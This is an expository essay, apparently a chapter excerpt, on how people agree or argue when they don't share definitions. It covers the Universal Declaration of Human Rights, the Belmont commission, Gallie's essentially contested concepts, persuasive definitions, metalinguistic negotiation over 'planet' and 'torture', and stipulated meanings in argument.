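In 1946 the United Nations created an 18-member Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, and asked it for an international bill of rights. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, thought somebody should first establish the philosophical principles. In the spring of 1947, it sent between 150 and 170 surveys to thinkers and institutions around the world and got about 60 replies. The anthropologist Mark Goodale tells the story in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018).

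Some of the replies were discouraging. The British critic Herbert Read wrote that the words "rights" and "freedoms" could not pass from one country to another without being misunderstood. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that liberals and authoritarians had no agreement to declare, and that any compromise would be "either empty or arbitrary". Like the chaplain's proposal, but on a much larger scale, his was to debate first, with a formal international debate on the principles of human dignity before any declaration.

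The commission did not follow Croce's advice. When it met in December 1947, most of its members apparently did not know that UNESCO had been conducting a survey, and they voted 8 to 4 against using the results or sending them to member states. Glendon, in *Foundations of Human Rights*, found that the members had surprisingly few discussions of why human beings have rights during two years of drafting. They also kept some answers out of the text. Brazil wanted Article 1 to say that God created people in his own image, and an earlier draft had said that people are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. The final version mentions neither God nor nature. On 10 December 1948, 48 countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none voted against it, and eight abstained.

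The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain explained how such an agreement was possible in a November 1947 speech to UNESCO, reprinted in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*. He distinguished practical conclusions from the justifications people give for them. A Christian and a rationalist may justify human rights in incompatible ways, and fight about it, but they can still write down the same principles of action. According to The New Republic's *Rights of Passage*, Maritain liked to say that he and his colleagues agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". He was certain that his own justification was the only sound one, and he called it "essentially important" to know who was right, but he denied that people have to settle this before they can work together.

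Maritain's account fits the vote well, but the abstentions show its limits. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa was building apartheid. These governments disagreed about which rights people have, as well as why they have them. People with different moral foundations can accept the same list of rights only as far as those foundations support the same rights. Maritain also saw that a list of rights leaves open how to interpret them. First Things' *Reflections on the UDHR* credits the French jurist René Cassin, who drafted much of the text, with answering Maritain's call for a framework, partly through the preamble. Even so, countries promised very little by voting for the Declaration, because it was not a binding treaty.

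### The Belmont commission

An American commission in the 1970s had to be more specific. Congress set it up to recommend national rules for research on human beings, after newspapers revealed in 1972 that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. The commission's 11 members included doctors, lawyers, psychologists and specialists in religious ethics. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. They described the experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

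Toulmin and Jonsen recalled that the commission's members usually agreed about what to recommend. The members considered one kind of case at a time and compared hard cases with easier ones. For example, a study that exposes a child to no more risk than a routine check-up is easier to accept than a riskier study that can't benefit the child, and the commission recommended stricter conditions for the second. When the members explained their votes, however, they appealed to different and sometimes incompatible principles. Toulmin and Jonsen concluded that the members had been surer of their judgments about cases than of any general principle meant to support them.

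This account is good evidence that a committee can reach detailed decisions without a common theory of right and wrong, although it comes from two participants who were using it to defend reasoning from cases. The commission did agree on some general statements, including the three principles in its Belmont Report (1979): respect for persons, beneficence and justice. But the members published that report after most of their reports on particular kinds of research, so they can't simply have derived their recommendations from it.

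They did not always agree about cases, either. In 1975 David Louisell, a law professor, dissented from recommendations that allowed some research on fetuses whose mothers were about to have abortions. He thought these fetuses deserved the same protection as any others. This difference about foundations led to different verdicts, and comparing cases did not resolve it. A definition of "wrong" would hardly have helped, since the members disagreed about what a fetus is owed.

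### Two kinds of incomplete agreement

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized agreements" and noted that they can be incomplete in two ways. People may agree about a particular case without agreeing on a theory that explains it, as the Belmont commissioners did. Or they may agree on an abstract principle without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases, as countries do when they all endorse equality.

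Sunstein thought that judges often do well to settle a case on modest grounds and leave the deeper ones alone. This lets them decide on time and change course more easily later, and the losing side isn't told that its deepest convictions are false. He accepted that without a theory, people may treat similar cases differently without noticing, and may agree on something unjust. The Chicago doctors of 1961 agreed to a remarkable extent on hiding cancer diagnoses from patients, and a demand that they explain why might have helped those patients.

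People who agree about one case may disagree about the next. Suppose the chaplain and the nurse both vote that the doctor should speak to the patient before Thursday, the chaplain because silence would be deceptive and the nurse because the patient might want to use the information. If the committee later discusses a patient who has no decision left to make, the two may well disagree. They will then have to discuss the second case on its merits, but that doesn't make deciding the first a mistake.

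Agreement on an abstract word such as "dignity" leaves much work for later. Rabkin's *What We Can Learn About Human Dignity from International Law* (2003) points out that the word appears in the preamble to the UN Charter and in the first sentence and first article of the Universal Declaration. Yet these founding documents do not define it. First Things' *The Bearable Lightness of Dignity* quotes Adam Schulman's suggestion that "dignity" served the statesmen behind them as "a placeholder", standing for some unspecified feature that gives people their rights.

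Judges later had to decide what "dignity" meant. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on a nightclub act in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, because it found that the act violated human dignity. The performer, Manuel Wackenheim, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the ban had left him without work, and argued that dignity consists in having a job. He lost in 2002. Both sides had appealed to dignity, and the Declaration does not specify whether dignity protects a person's choices or limits them.

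McCrudden (2008) argues in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* that this is typical. Beyond a minimum core, he finds little common understanding of what dignity requires, and its meaning varies between jurisdictions and sometimes changes within one. Other scholars reply that the core matters more than the disagreements around it. The core does rule out a lot, since hardly any court would say that torture respects a person's dignity. But it was little help to Wackenheim, because his case fell outside it.

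The drafters could hardly have settled all this in 1948, and if they had waited for a definition, there might have been no Declaration. By leaving "dignity" undefined, they left part of the decision to judges, who would at least have particular cases in front of them. The hospital committee already has a particular case, so it can't leave the word undefined for the same reason. Every member could vote for a motion telling the doctor to respect the patient's dignity, and the doctor would still not know whether to speak to the patient before Thursday.

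## When the definition is itself what people disagree about

Suppose the committee tries to save the motion by defining "dignity" first. The nurse proposes that respecting patients' dignity means letting them make their own decisions with all the facts. The surgeon proposes that it means not exposing them to fears they can do nothing about. Under the nurse's definition the doctor should speak to the patient before Thursday, and under the surgeon's the doctor may wait. Everybody can see this, so the members will probably vote for whichever definition gives the answer they already favour. They will still be having their original argument, though it will now look like an argument about a word.

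The committee can't settle this definition before the practical question, because choosing the definition more or less is the practical question.

### Gallie's endless championship

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some concepts are bound to produce arguments like this. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) explained the idea with an imaginary sport like skittles. One team relies on fast bowling, another on accuracy, and others on height, swerve or spin, although every bowler needs a little of each. Nobody keeps score, there are no referees, and the season never ends. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters are convinced that their team does. One team may have the largest and loudest crowd now, but the other crowds don't accept that as proof and keep trying to win people over.

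In Gallie's bowling example, the teams' supporters disagree about what good bowling is as well as who is good at it. An outsider might suggest holding separate championships for qualities such as speed and accuracy. Gallie replied that the teams are competing for the same title if they all learned the game from one admired team and are all trying to play as it did, though they value different things in that team's play.

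Gallie called a concept essentially contested if it meets conditions like these:

1. People use it to credit something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. Changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, and nobody can predict how.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and uses it against them.
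6. All sides accept the authority of an original example, as the teams do.
7. It is plausible that the competition between them keeps the achievement alive or improves it.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the last two to distinguish these concepts from words that merely confuse people, as "round" confused James's campers.

Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies Gallie's idea to medical professionalism. Some doctors stress autonomy and self-regulation, while others stress transparency and accountability to the public. Both camps claim to carry on the tradition of William Osler, a Canadian physician who died in 1919. Bowker thinks that neither camp has its facts wrong, and that deciding which of these goods matters more is a moral judgement.

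### Is "democracy" essentially contested?

Gallie's main examples were art, social justice, democracy and the Christian life. He admitted that none of them fits all seven conditions perfectly, but democracy comes close.

It is a term of praise, perhaps the strongest one in politics. The achievement has several parts, and Gallie listed three: citizens can choose and remove their governments, they can all reach positions of leadership whatever their race, creed or sex, and they continuously take part in political life. People rank these differently. Many in the West treat the first as an absolute requirement, but Gallie thought that a society could do very well on the other two, and have a government that responds to public opinion, without competing parties or secret ballots. (One might doubt how long a government that nobody can remove would stay responsive.)

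The concept is also open, because people expect more or less of a democracy as circumstances change. Each side uses the word against the other. When Gallie was writing, the Soviet Union's allies in eastern Europe called themselves "people's democracies", which their Western critics thought absurd. Gallie took the original example to be a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and he noted that many different movements claim to be inspired by the French Revolution. He was least sure about the seventh condition. He thought competition over the word might improve democracy, but conceded that it might also inflame conflicts between nations.

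Some invented scores show how the ranking of the parts affects the answer, though Gallie would not have wanted anyone to keep score. Suppose three countries get marks out of ten for two of the parts:

| Country | Power to remove governments | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

If w is the weight that somebody gives to removing governments, and 1 − w the weight they give to participation, A is more democratic than B when

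9w + 4(1 − w) > 5w + 7(1 − w)

which works out as w > 3/7, or about 43%. Two people who accept every mark in the table can therefore disagree about whether A or B is more democratic. But C comes last whatever the weights are. A concept can be contested and still have plenty of uncontested applications, and a person who calls C the most democratic of the three has made a mistake.

This partly answers a common complaint about Gallie, that if nobody can show one use of "democracy" to be the best, any eccentric use is as valid as any other. Gallie expected to be accused of betraying reason, but his conditions do exclude some uses. A dictator who uses "democracy" to mean only "a country that obeys me" comes last in the table and has also abandoned the tradition that the sixth condition requires.

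### Do such disputes have to be endless?

Gallie made two further claims about these disputes: that people can conduct them rationally, and that no argument can ever resolve them.

He supported the first with a story about a wavering fan of a team that balances speed and accuracy. The fan watches a superb display of fast bowling, sees more clearly what speed contributed to the play of the original team that everyone admires, and changes sides. His friends stay loyal, but they admit that their own team now has to produce something as good, so the display had some force even for people it did not convert. The same can happen in politics, when somebody who cares mostly about elections learns how few poor citizens in their country ever stand for office. Gallie concluded that a dispute can be rational even if the people in it will never all agree, which seems right.

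His case for the second claim is much weaker. He wrote that it seems impossible to find a general principle for deciding which team has done best, but his conditions show only that people can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves. There could still be much better reasons for some rankings than for others. Parts of the dispute about democracy have also ended. In 1970 many Swiss men thought they lived in a model democracy, although women could not vote in federal elections. Women won that vote in 1971, and hardly anyone in Switzerland would now defend using the word that way.

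Other critics look for the source of the disputes outside the concept. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* accepts that arguments about democracy seem endless but traces them to political practice. *Essential Contestants, Essential Contests* (2017) recommends studying the people who contest the concept, especially social movements. If this is right, arguments about democracy last because new groups keep demanding a share of power, and the arguments might die down if fewer groups made such demands.

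Even if a dispute over a definition can eventually be settled, it may continue long after someone who wants a definition first has to make a decision. People have been arguing about democracy since long before the French Revolution, but a doctor may need an answer within days.

### One concept and several conceptions

Such different rankings of the parts of democracy raise the question of what makes it a single subject. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls answered a similar question by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People who disagree about justice can still agree on the concept, which is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.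 A libertarian and a socialist have different conceptions because they give different answers to the same question.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied this distinction to instructions. Suppose a father tells his children not to treat other people unfairly, with a few examples in mind, such as cheating at games. Years later, one of his children persuades him that something he didn't have in mind, and perhaps used to do himself, is also unfair. He would probably say that his instruction had covered it all along, because he had told the children to be fair rather than to follow his own theory of fairness.

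Dworkin read the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in the US Constitution in the same way. The drafters accepted the death penalty, but on his reading they laid down the concept of cruelty, not their own conception of it, so later judges have to decide for themselves whether the death penalty is cruel. Opponents reply that this gives judges a power voters never gave them. Whoever is right, the drafters did not define "cruel", and nobody could define it now without taking a side on the death penalty.

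According to Marossi (2021), the philosopher Christine Swanton used Rawls's distinction to interpret Gallie. The distinction fits well, because the teams share one concept of playing best but have different conceptions of it. But it does not make disputes endless. Rawls thought his own conception of justice was better than its rivals and argued for it over several hundred pages.

It is sometimes hard to tell what belongs to a concept and what belongs to a particular conception of it. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. One could call this a cynical conception of justice, or say that he has no conception of justice at all, because the strong may benefit from very arbitrary distinctions. People who disagree about this can't appeal to the concept to settle it, since they disagree about what the concept includes.

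### Persuasive definitions

In 1938, Charles Stevenson published an article about what he called persuasive definitions, which people use to change what others admire by changing what a word means. Words like "culture" carry both a description and a feeling. Someone giving a persuasive definition changes the description but keeps the feeling, so that the admiration or contempt moves to something new.

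In one of Stevenson's examples, a speaker says that a man lacks culture because he has had little education and his literary references are obvious. Another speaker agrees about the education but replies that culture, in the true sense, means imaginative sensitivity and originality, and that the man has plenty of both. The second speaker wants people to give imagination the respect they have been giving to learning, and he has told nobody anything new about the man. Stevenson noticed that "true" and "real" often introduce such definitions, and the nurse and the surgeon could have begun theirs with "true dignity means".

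Hitchcock's example of a person who defines marriage in order to advocate a position is of the same kind.

Stevenson did not think persuasive definitions were always tricks. He later wrote that "to choose a definition is to plead a cause" if the word arouses strong feelings. But such a definition gives no reason to support the cause. The first speaker could accept the new definition of "culture" and then ask why imagination deserves as much respect as learning. Somebody would have to answer with reasons, which they could have given without redefining anything.

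### Disagreeing while meaning different things

Stevenson's theory depends on his view that words have an emotional meaning. Plunkett and Sundell, whose article retells Hare's story of the missionary, keep Stevenson's observation about these disputes but don't rely on that assumption. They call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when people argue implicitly about how a word should be used by using it in competing ways.

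They start from an example by the linguist Chris Barker. Two people at a party can both see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is. One, a visitor, asks what counts as tall in this country, and the other says, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." Since the visitor can already see Feynman's height, the reply only teaches them something about how "tall" is used locally.

People can also disagree about how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't, even though they may agree completely about how it tastes. Cooks tend to stop adding chillies once everybody calls a dish spicy, so Callie defends her plan to add more by rejecting the word.

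Callers to a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They all knew what he had won. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that one side used "athlete" for people and animals and the other only for people, so each side's claim was true in its own sense. They still disagreed about which sense to use, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of honour.

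This matters for an inference that philosophers often make:

1. One person says "X is F", another says "X is not F", and they really disagree.
2. So what the first person literally says conflicts with what the second literally says.
3. So they mean the same thing by "F".

Plunkett and Sundell accept the step from 2 to 3, with a few exceptions, but dispute the step from 1 to 2. Suppose somebody says that a helium atom has one proton in its nucleus, and a chemist replies that it has two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", and listeners infer that the speaker means "exactly one". Both sentences are then literally true, yet the two speakers disagree about something that neither of them literally said. Both mean the same thing by "proton", so this example shows only that real disagreement doesn't require a literal conflict. The "athlete" example goes further,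 since the two sides there mean different things by the word, and that is why their claims don't literally conflict.

Hare's argument about the missionary and the Moral Twin Earth argument both rely on the inference from disagreement to shared meaning. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, the missionary and the islanders may disagree about how to use "good", or about which qualities should guide people's lives, without meaning the same thing by the word. In that case, their disagreement alone can't prove that they mean the same thing, though they still might.

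It also removes the first half of the meaning claim, that people disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words. Even if the surgeon and the chaplain did use "wrong" in different senses, they could still disagree about which sense the committee should use when it advises a doctor.

In *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Sodoma (2021) imagines people from two communities with different moral norms arguing about whether it is wrong to eat animals. A moral relativist thinks each may be right by their own community's norms, but then they don't seem to disagree, and neither has an obvious reason to reconsider. By contrast, two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 should both check their sums. Sodoma argues that relativists can treat the moral argument as a metalinguistic negotiation, and so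 say that the two people really disagree and may have reason to reconsider their views.

### Pluto and the price of tomatoes

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted on what a planet is. A year earlier, astronomers had announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris presumably was too, and there might be many more. One draft definition would have raised the number of planets from nine to twelve. Under the definition the IAU adopted, a planet of our solar system must orbit the sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so there are now eight planets.

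The astronomers were choosing a precising definition of "planet"; they had learned nothing new about Pluto that week. They chose it because a body that dominates its orbit differs from one of a large swarm in ways that matter to people who study how the solar system formed. Some geologists still prefer to call any round body of roughly the right kind a planet, because they study surfaces and interiors.

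People could understand the vote on Pluto and still object to it. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, imagines a conversation in which one person says that Pluto is a planet, another explains the new definition, and the first replies that they don't accept it. Both know all the facts about Pluto and the vote. Rudolph follows the philosopher Amie Thomasson in treating a dispute as merely verbal if people stop arguing once they learn what the other side means. If they carry on, they may be negotiating how to use the word.

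Outside astronomy, very little depended on whether Pluto counted as a planet. Publishers had to change their textbooks. In 2007 the New Mexico House of Representatives resolved that Pluto is a planet whenever it passes over the state, where Pluto's discoverer had lived for many years. A spacecraft was already on its way to Pluto when the astronomers voted, and it flew past in 2015 as planned. Anyone who disliked the definition could easily ignore it, and geologists and astronomers could each use "planet" in their own way.

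People can't always keep using a word in different ways like this. Plunkett and Sundell discuss a biologist who says that tomatoes are fruit and a chef who says they aren't. Plunkett and Sundell think the biologist's use is objectively better in a biology class, because it groups together things that belong together in nature, while the chef's is better in a kitchen. But in 1893 the US Supreme Court had to choose between the two uses, because a tariff law taxed imported vegetables and let fruit in free. The Court followed ordinary usage, and importers had to pay the tax. Agreeing to stop using the word "vegetable" would hardly have helped them, because the word was in the law.

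### Torture

Plunkett and Sundell's most serious example is a dispute about whether waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that the prisoner feels they are drowning, is torture. The speaker who says it is follows the United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984, which covers severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, that officials inflict on purpose, for example to obtain information or to punish. The speaker who says it isn't follows a 2002 memo by US Justice Department lawyers, under which physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure, impairment of a bodily function or even death.

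The two speakers may agree about what interrogators do and how prisoners react. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the second speaker also conveys that the narrower use is the right one for legal and moral discussions of how to treat prisoners, and therefore that waterboarding is acceptable in the relevant sense.

Whether an act counted as torture had serious legal consequences. States that join the convention must make torture a crime, may not excuse it by citing war or any other emergency, and may not send people to countries where they would be in danger of it. The convention's rules on lesser forms of cruel treatment are weaker. Under American law, torturing someone abroad is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by life in prison or death if the victim dies. On the same day as the 2002 memo, the same office told the CIA in a second, secret memo that waterboarding a particular prisoner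 would not break this law. The CIA then waterboarded him at least 83 times in a month.

Chalmers's ban on the disputed word would still have been useful here. Without "torture", the two speakers would have to say whether interrogators should be allowed to make prisoners feel that they are drowning. But the ban could not settle the legal question, because the convention and the American statute use the word, and an interrogator's freedom could depend on whether it applied. This suggests that an argument about a definition usually isn't worth having if the people involved can describe their disagreement in other words and nothing else depends on the label. It may be unavoidable if a law, a contract or a hospital's rules attach consequences to the word.

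Even then, a definition may resolve less than people hope. The Justice Department withdrew the memo in 2004 after it leaked, and its lawyers replaced the definition with a broader one. But they said in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about how to treat detainees would have been the same under the new standard. Similarly, two people who accept the UN's definition can still disagree about whether the suffering is severe.

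The lawyers may not even have been negotiating. They presented the memo as an account of what an existing statute meant. If both sides used "torture" for whatever the statute forbids, they meant the same thing by it, and at least one side was mistaken about the law, as Burge's patient was mistaken about arthritis. Critics had a strong argument that the lawyers were mistaken, because they had taken the phrase about organ failure from laws on health benefits, where it helps to define a medical emergency. The negotiation account fits better when people are deciding what a future law should cover, or when members of the public argue about which acts deserve a word that condemns so strongly.

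### Whether people know they are arguing about words

A natural objection is that people in these disputes don't think they are talking about words. Someone who says waterboarding is torture would probably insist they are talking about waterboarding.

Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers have no reliable intuitions about how a disagreement gets expressed, a question even linguists find difficult. People can tell that they disagree, that the disagreement is worth having, and that it bears on what happens to prisoners, and under the analysis they are right about all three. This reply works for those three judgments, but many speakers also feel that they are describing what the interrogators did, and the analysis implies that this is at least partly an error.

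Rudolph discusses a real case of this kind. In 2019 the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the American colonists declared independence. A group of historians demanded a correction, calling the errors "matters of verifiable fact". The magazine's editor and other defenders said the passage was historical interpretation. Rudolph assumes that both sides agreed about what the various colonists had said about slavery. If so, they disagreed about how many colonists must share a motive before it counts as a primary reason of "the colonists". Rudolph thinks this was probably a metalinguistic negotiation, even though one side denied it.

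She explains such cases by keeping track of two things that people take for granted in a conversation: what the world might be like and how they might use their words. Suppose two people know that Pluto is round and has not cleared its orbit, but they haven't settled whether to use "planet" in a way that requires a cleared orbit. The person who says "Pluto is a planet" tries to rule out the use that requires one, and the person who denies it tries to rule out the use that doesn't. If both succeeded, no use would be left, so they disagree. Now suppose two people have already accepted the IAU's definition but don't know whether Pluto has cleared its orbit. If one of them says "Pluto is a planet", they rule out the possibility that it hasn't, and the use of the word doesn't change. So one can't tell from the sentence alone whether a dispute is about facts or about words.

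A competing explanation is that speakers hint at the message about the word. When somebody asks for petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner, the passer-by hints that it is open. In *How should we explain metalinguistic disputes?*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, Stöger (2026) argues that this explanation has trouble with speakers who don't realize they are arguing about a word, or who deny it. It is odd to say that people are hinting at something they would sincerely reject. Stöger finds models like Rudolph's more promising because they don't require speakers to know what kind of dispute they are in.

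Other critics conclude that metalinguistic negotiations are much rarer than Plunkett and Sundell suppose. They object that the theory implies that huge numbers of competent speakers don't know what they are saying. On their view, people can convey a message about a word in this way only if they know that they are using it in different senses. Oscar and Callie might know this about "spicy", but most people who argue about justice don't think they are using the word in two senses.

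Plunkett and Sundell (2023) reply in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that they have rarely tried to prove that any particular dispute is a negotiation. To show that a disagreement doesn't prove shared meaning, they need only show that negotiation is a plausible explanation of it. But if the critics are right that negotiations are rare, a real disagreement is still fairly good evidence that people mean the same thing. The question is partly empirical, and researchers could study it by asking people in real disputes what would change their minds.

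### Beautiful for the wrong reasons

Marques (2017) objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating about a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for a dispute about values. She mainly targets a later proposal by Sundell, who suggested that words like "beautiful" and "tasty" work much as "tall" does, and seem to express values because people negotiate over how to apply them.

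To show that negotiation is not sufficient, Marques describes a bad art critic who cares only about money and fame. He has always refused to praise a painter whose work is exceptional. Then she seduces him, and he writes that her painting is beautiful. His use of the word serves the interests of the people involved, and he may be pressing his readers to adopt it, but his reasons have nothing to do with beauty. Marques argues that if the meaning of "beautiful" doesn't require any standard of beauty, then a negotiation over the word doesn't either.

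She says the same about "tall". Adults may argue about whether a child counts as tall because they want to know if the child can ride a roller coaster or is growing normally. The first argument is about safety and the second about health, and the word "tall" doesn't determine which one they are having.

Plunkett and Sundell can accept much of this. In their 2023 article they allow that people negotiate with very different motives and standards, and their view never required every negotiation to be about values. The example is a bigger problem for Sundell's stronger proposal. If a dispute about beauty is only a negotiation over how to use the word "beautiful", Sundell has to explain why an infatuated critic's reasons are the wrong kind. The natural explanation is that the word already has something to do with beauty.

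People surely don't need to negotiate over a word to dispute a value. Suppose the nurse and the chaplain both use "wrong" to mean "what the committee has most reason to advise against". They could still weigh honesty and fear differently, and so disagree about whether waiting is wrong. They would literally contradict each other, and neither would be trying to change how the other speaks. Marques concludes that a full account of value talk has to include more about values than the negotiation account does.

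### What negotiators still have to share

Other critics turn Plunkett and Sundell's reasoning against them. Plunkett and Sundell infer that two people mean different things by "torture" partly because they apply the word differently even when they agree on the facts. They explain the remaining disagreement by saying that both people have views about which meaning should play a certain role, such as guiding how states treat prisoners. But the two will probably also differ about what this role is. One may think that the word should mark a violation of human dignity, and the other that it should mark the point where no gain in security could justify the pain. If applying a word differently shows that people have different meanings in mind, then differing about the role in this way should show that they have different roles in mind. In that case they don't disagree about the role either, and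 the explanation fails.

Plunkett and Sundell have a fairly good answer for "torture", because the word's role doesn't depend entirely on what the two speakers have in mind. The convention and the statute attach duties and penalties to the word, and two people can disagree about which acts should trigger them even if they have different theories of why. "Spicy" gets its role from the kitchen in much the same way, but nothing so definite fixes the role of "good" or "fair".

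The critics also argue that shared meanings best explain how people behave in moral and legal arguments. Each side treats the other's evidence and examples as relevant to a shared question, and expects that one of them may turn out to be wrong. People who were only promoting their own definitions would have less reason to do this. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that arguments about how to use a word can also have better and worse answers, as when a biologist argues for calling tomatoes fruit. Even so, the critics' account is simpler for most moral disputes, in which people don't suggest they are using a word in a new sense and would readily give up their definition if it led to the wrong verdict.

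The word "should" raises a harder problem. In a metalinguistic negotiation, people disagree about how they should use some other word. If they also mean different things by "should", one could treat that as a second negotiation, about how they should use "should", but the same problem arises there. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that the most basic evaluative words are harder for their account than words like "athlete". Either people share the meaning of at least one of these basic words, or at some point their disagreement consists only of wanting incompatible things.

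A nurse and a surgeon are arguing about "dignity". The nurse wants the doctor to speak to the patient before Thursday, and the surgeon wants the doctor to wait. Unless the hospital's rules attach some duty to the word "dignity", they would do better to argue directly about when the doctor should speak to the patient.

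## How to argue from stated assumptions

The nurse and the surgeon can argue directly about when the doctor should speak to the patient, but they still have to take some things for granted. They can do this with stated assumptions, which are meanings or premises that people openly adopt for one argument without claiming they are correct. For example, the chaplain can agree to use "wrong" in the surgeon's sense during the argument and still think the surgeon misunderstands morality.

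### Agreeing where to start

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst divided an ideal discussion into four stages. In the confrontation stage, people find out that they disagree. In the opening stage, they agree who will defend what, which rules they will follow and which premises they all accept. They give their arguments in the argumentation stage, and in the concluding stage they decide whether those arguments have settled the disagreement. In practice, people usually leave the opening stage implicit.

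In *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage*, Krabbe (2006) collected the tasks that the two scholars assign to the opening stage, which include choosing a system of logic and deciding whether appeals to authority count. Agreeing on definitions is not a separate task, though people could adopt a definition as a premise.

Krabbe thinks the list is already too long. People can't tell in advance which premises they will need, and if they stop to argue about one, that argument needs its own opening stage. He recalls that delegates to the Paris peace talks on Vietnam debated the shape of the table for months.

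Agreeing on too much is also a problem. Krabbe imagines Polonius trying to convince Ophelia that dolphins are astoundingly intelligent. Before they start, she grants that any species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent, and that scientific journals are good authorities. Polonius has just read in a journal that dolphins use proper names, so she has practically lost before he gives his first argument.

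Krabbe suggests leaving many of the premises until they come up. In the opening stage, people would only offer, accept and reject proposals, without arguing for them. The hospital committee could do this in five minutes. The nurse offers three premises: the diagnosis is certain, the patient can make their own decisions, and the doctor must not lie in answer to a direct question. Everyone accepts them. The chaplain then offers the premise that silence is a kind of lie. The surgeon rejects it, so the chaplain will have to argue for it later.

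### Stipulating a meaning for one argument

People can also agree on a temporary meaning for a word. Someone announces the meaning, says how long it will last, and keeps to it. In *Deciding What We Mean*, Peet (2023) announces that "fish" will mean creatures with fins that live in water, but only within that paper. If he then writes that fish is the only seafood he enjoys, his readers can conclude that he doesn't enjoy shellfish, but not that he doesn't enjoy whale, because whales are fish under his definition.

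Peet argues that a stipulation works by changing what other people can fairly hold the speaker to. Some stipulations fail because listeners are still entitled to hold the speaker to the word's usual meaning. For example, a man who announces that he will use a racial slur to mean "lazy people who don't pay taxes", and then uses it to say that such people don't belong in his country, has still said something racist.

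Legislators often stipulate meanings, but legislative drafters are reluctant to define words. The Department of Justice Canada tells drafters to define a term only if its meaning in the law differs from the common one, and not just because it is technical. A drafting manual from The Commonwealth also starts from the ordinary meaning of words, and recommends definitions for narrowing or widening that meaning, or for vague words such as "vehicle". A drafter who followed this advice would probably define "withholding" for the committee, since its members use the word differently, and leave "patient" undefined.

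A stipulation can't prove anything about the world, although it can look as if it does. Suppose the surgeon argues:

1. By "wrong", I mean "harmful to the patient's health".
2. Waiting until Friday will not harm the patient's health.
3. So waiting is not wrong.
4. So the doctor may wait.

Step 3 only repeats step 2 in other words. Step 4 needs another premise, that doctors may do anything that doesn't harm a patient's health, and the chaplain has no reason to grant it. The surgeon has assumed his conclusion by relying on the ordinary sense of "wrong", in which people may do whatever isn't wrong.

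Van Laar (1998), in *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions*, discusses a similar argument: everything the law prescribes is obligatory, people deserve disapproval for not doing what is obligatory, and so they deserve disapproval for not doing what the law prescribes. An opponent can object that "obligatory" means "legally required" in the first premise and "morally required" in the second. The speaker could reply by stipulating that the word means both, but would then have to show that everything the law prescribes is morally required, which is what the opponent doubted.

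As a safeguard, Pascal recommended replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs. The surgeon's conclusion then becomes "Waiting is not harmful to the patient's health, so the doctor may wait", and readers can see that it lacks a reason why a delay that doesn't harm the patient's health is permissible.

### Drifting back to the ordinary meaning

The safeguard is necessary because people find it hard to stick to a new meaning for an old word. Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, reports experiments with sentences such as these:

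- Joe sees the problems that lie ahead.
- Jack sees the problems he left behind.

"Sees" means "knows about" in both sentences. People usually know more about their past problems than their future ones, and when participants read paraphrases with "knows", they found the sentence about the past more plausible. With "sees", they found the one about the future more plausible. Their pupils also widened, and they read more slowly, when they reached words like "left behind". According to Fischer, "sees" leads readers to assume that the thing is in front of the person, and this assumption influences their judgment even though they know it doesn't follow.

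Fischer argues that a writer who announces a special sense of a word can still slip back into the ordinary one, and gives A. J. Ayer as an example. Ayer distinguished the ordinary sense of "see" from a special one, in which Macbeth "sees" a dagger if he has an experience like that of seeing one. He then reasoned that since there was no physical dagger, Macbeth must have seen something else, a private mental object. But in the special sense, nothing has to be there for Macbeth to see. According to Fischer, Ayer had returned to the ordinary sense within a single paragraph.

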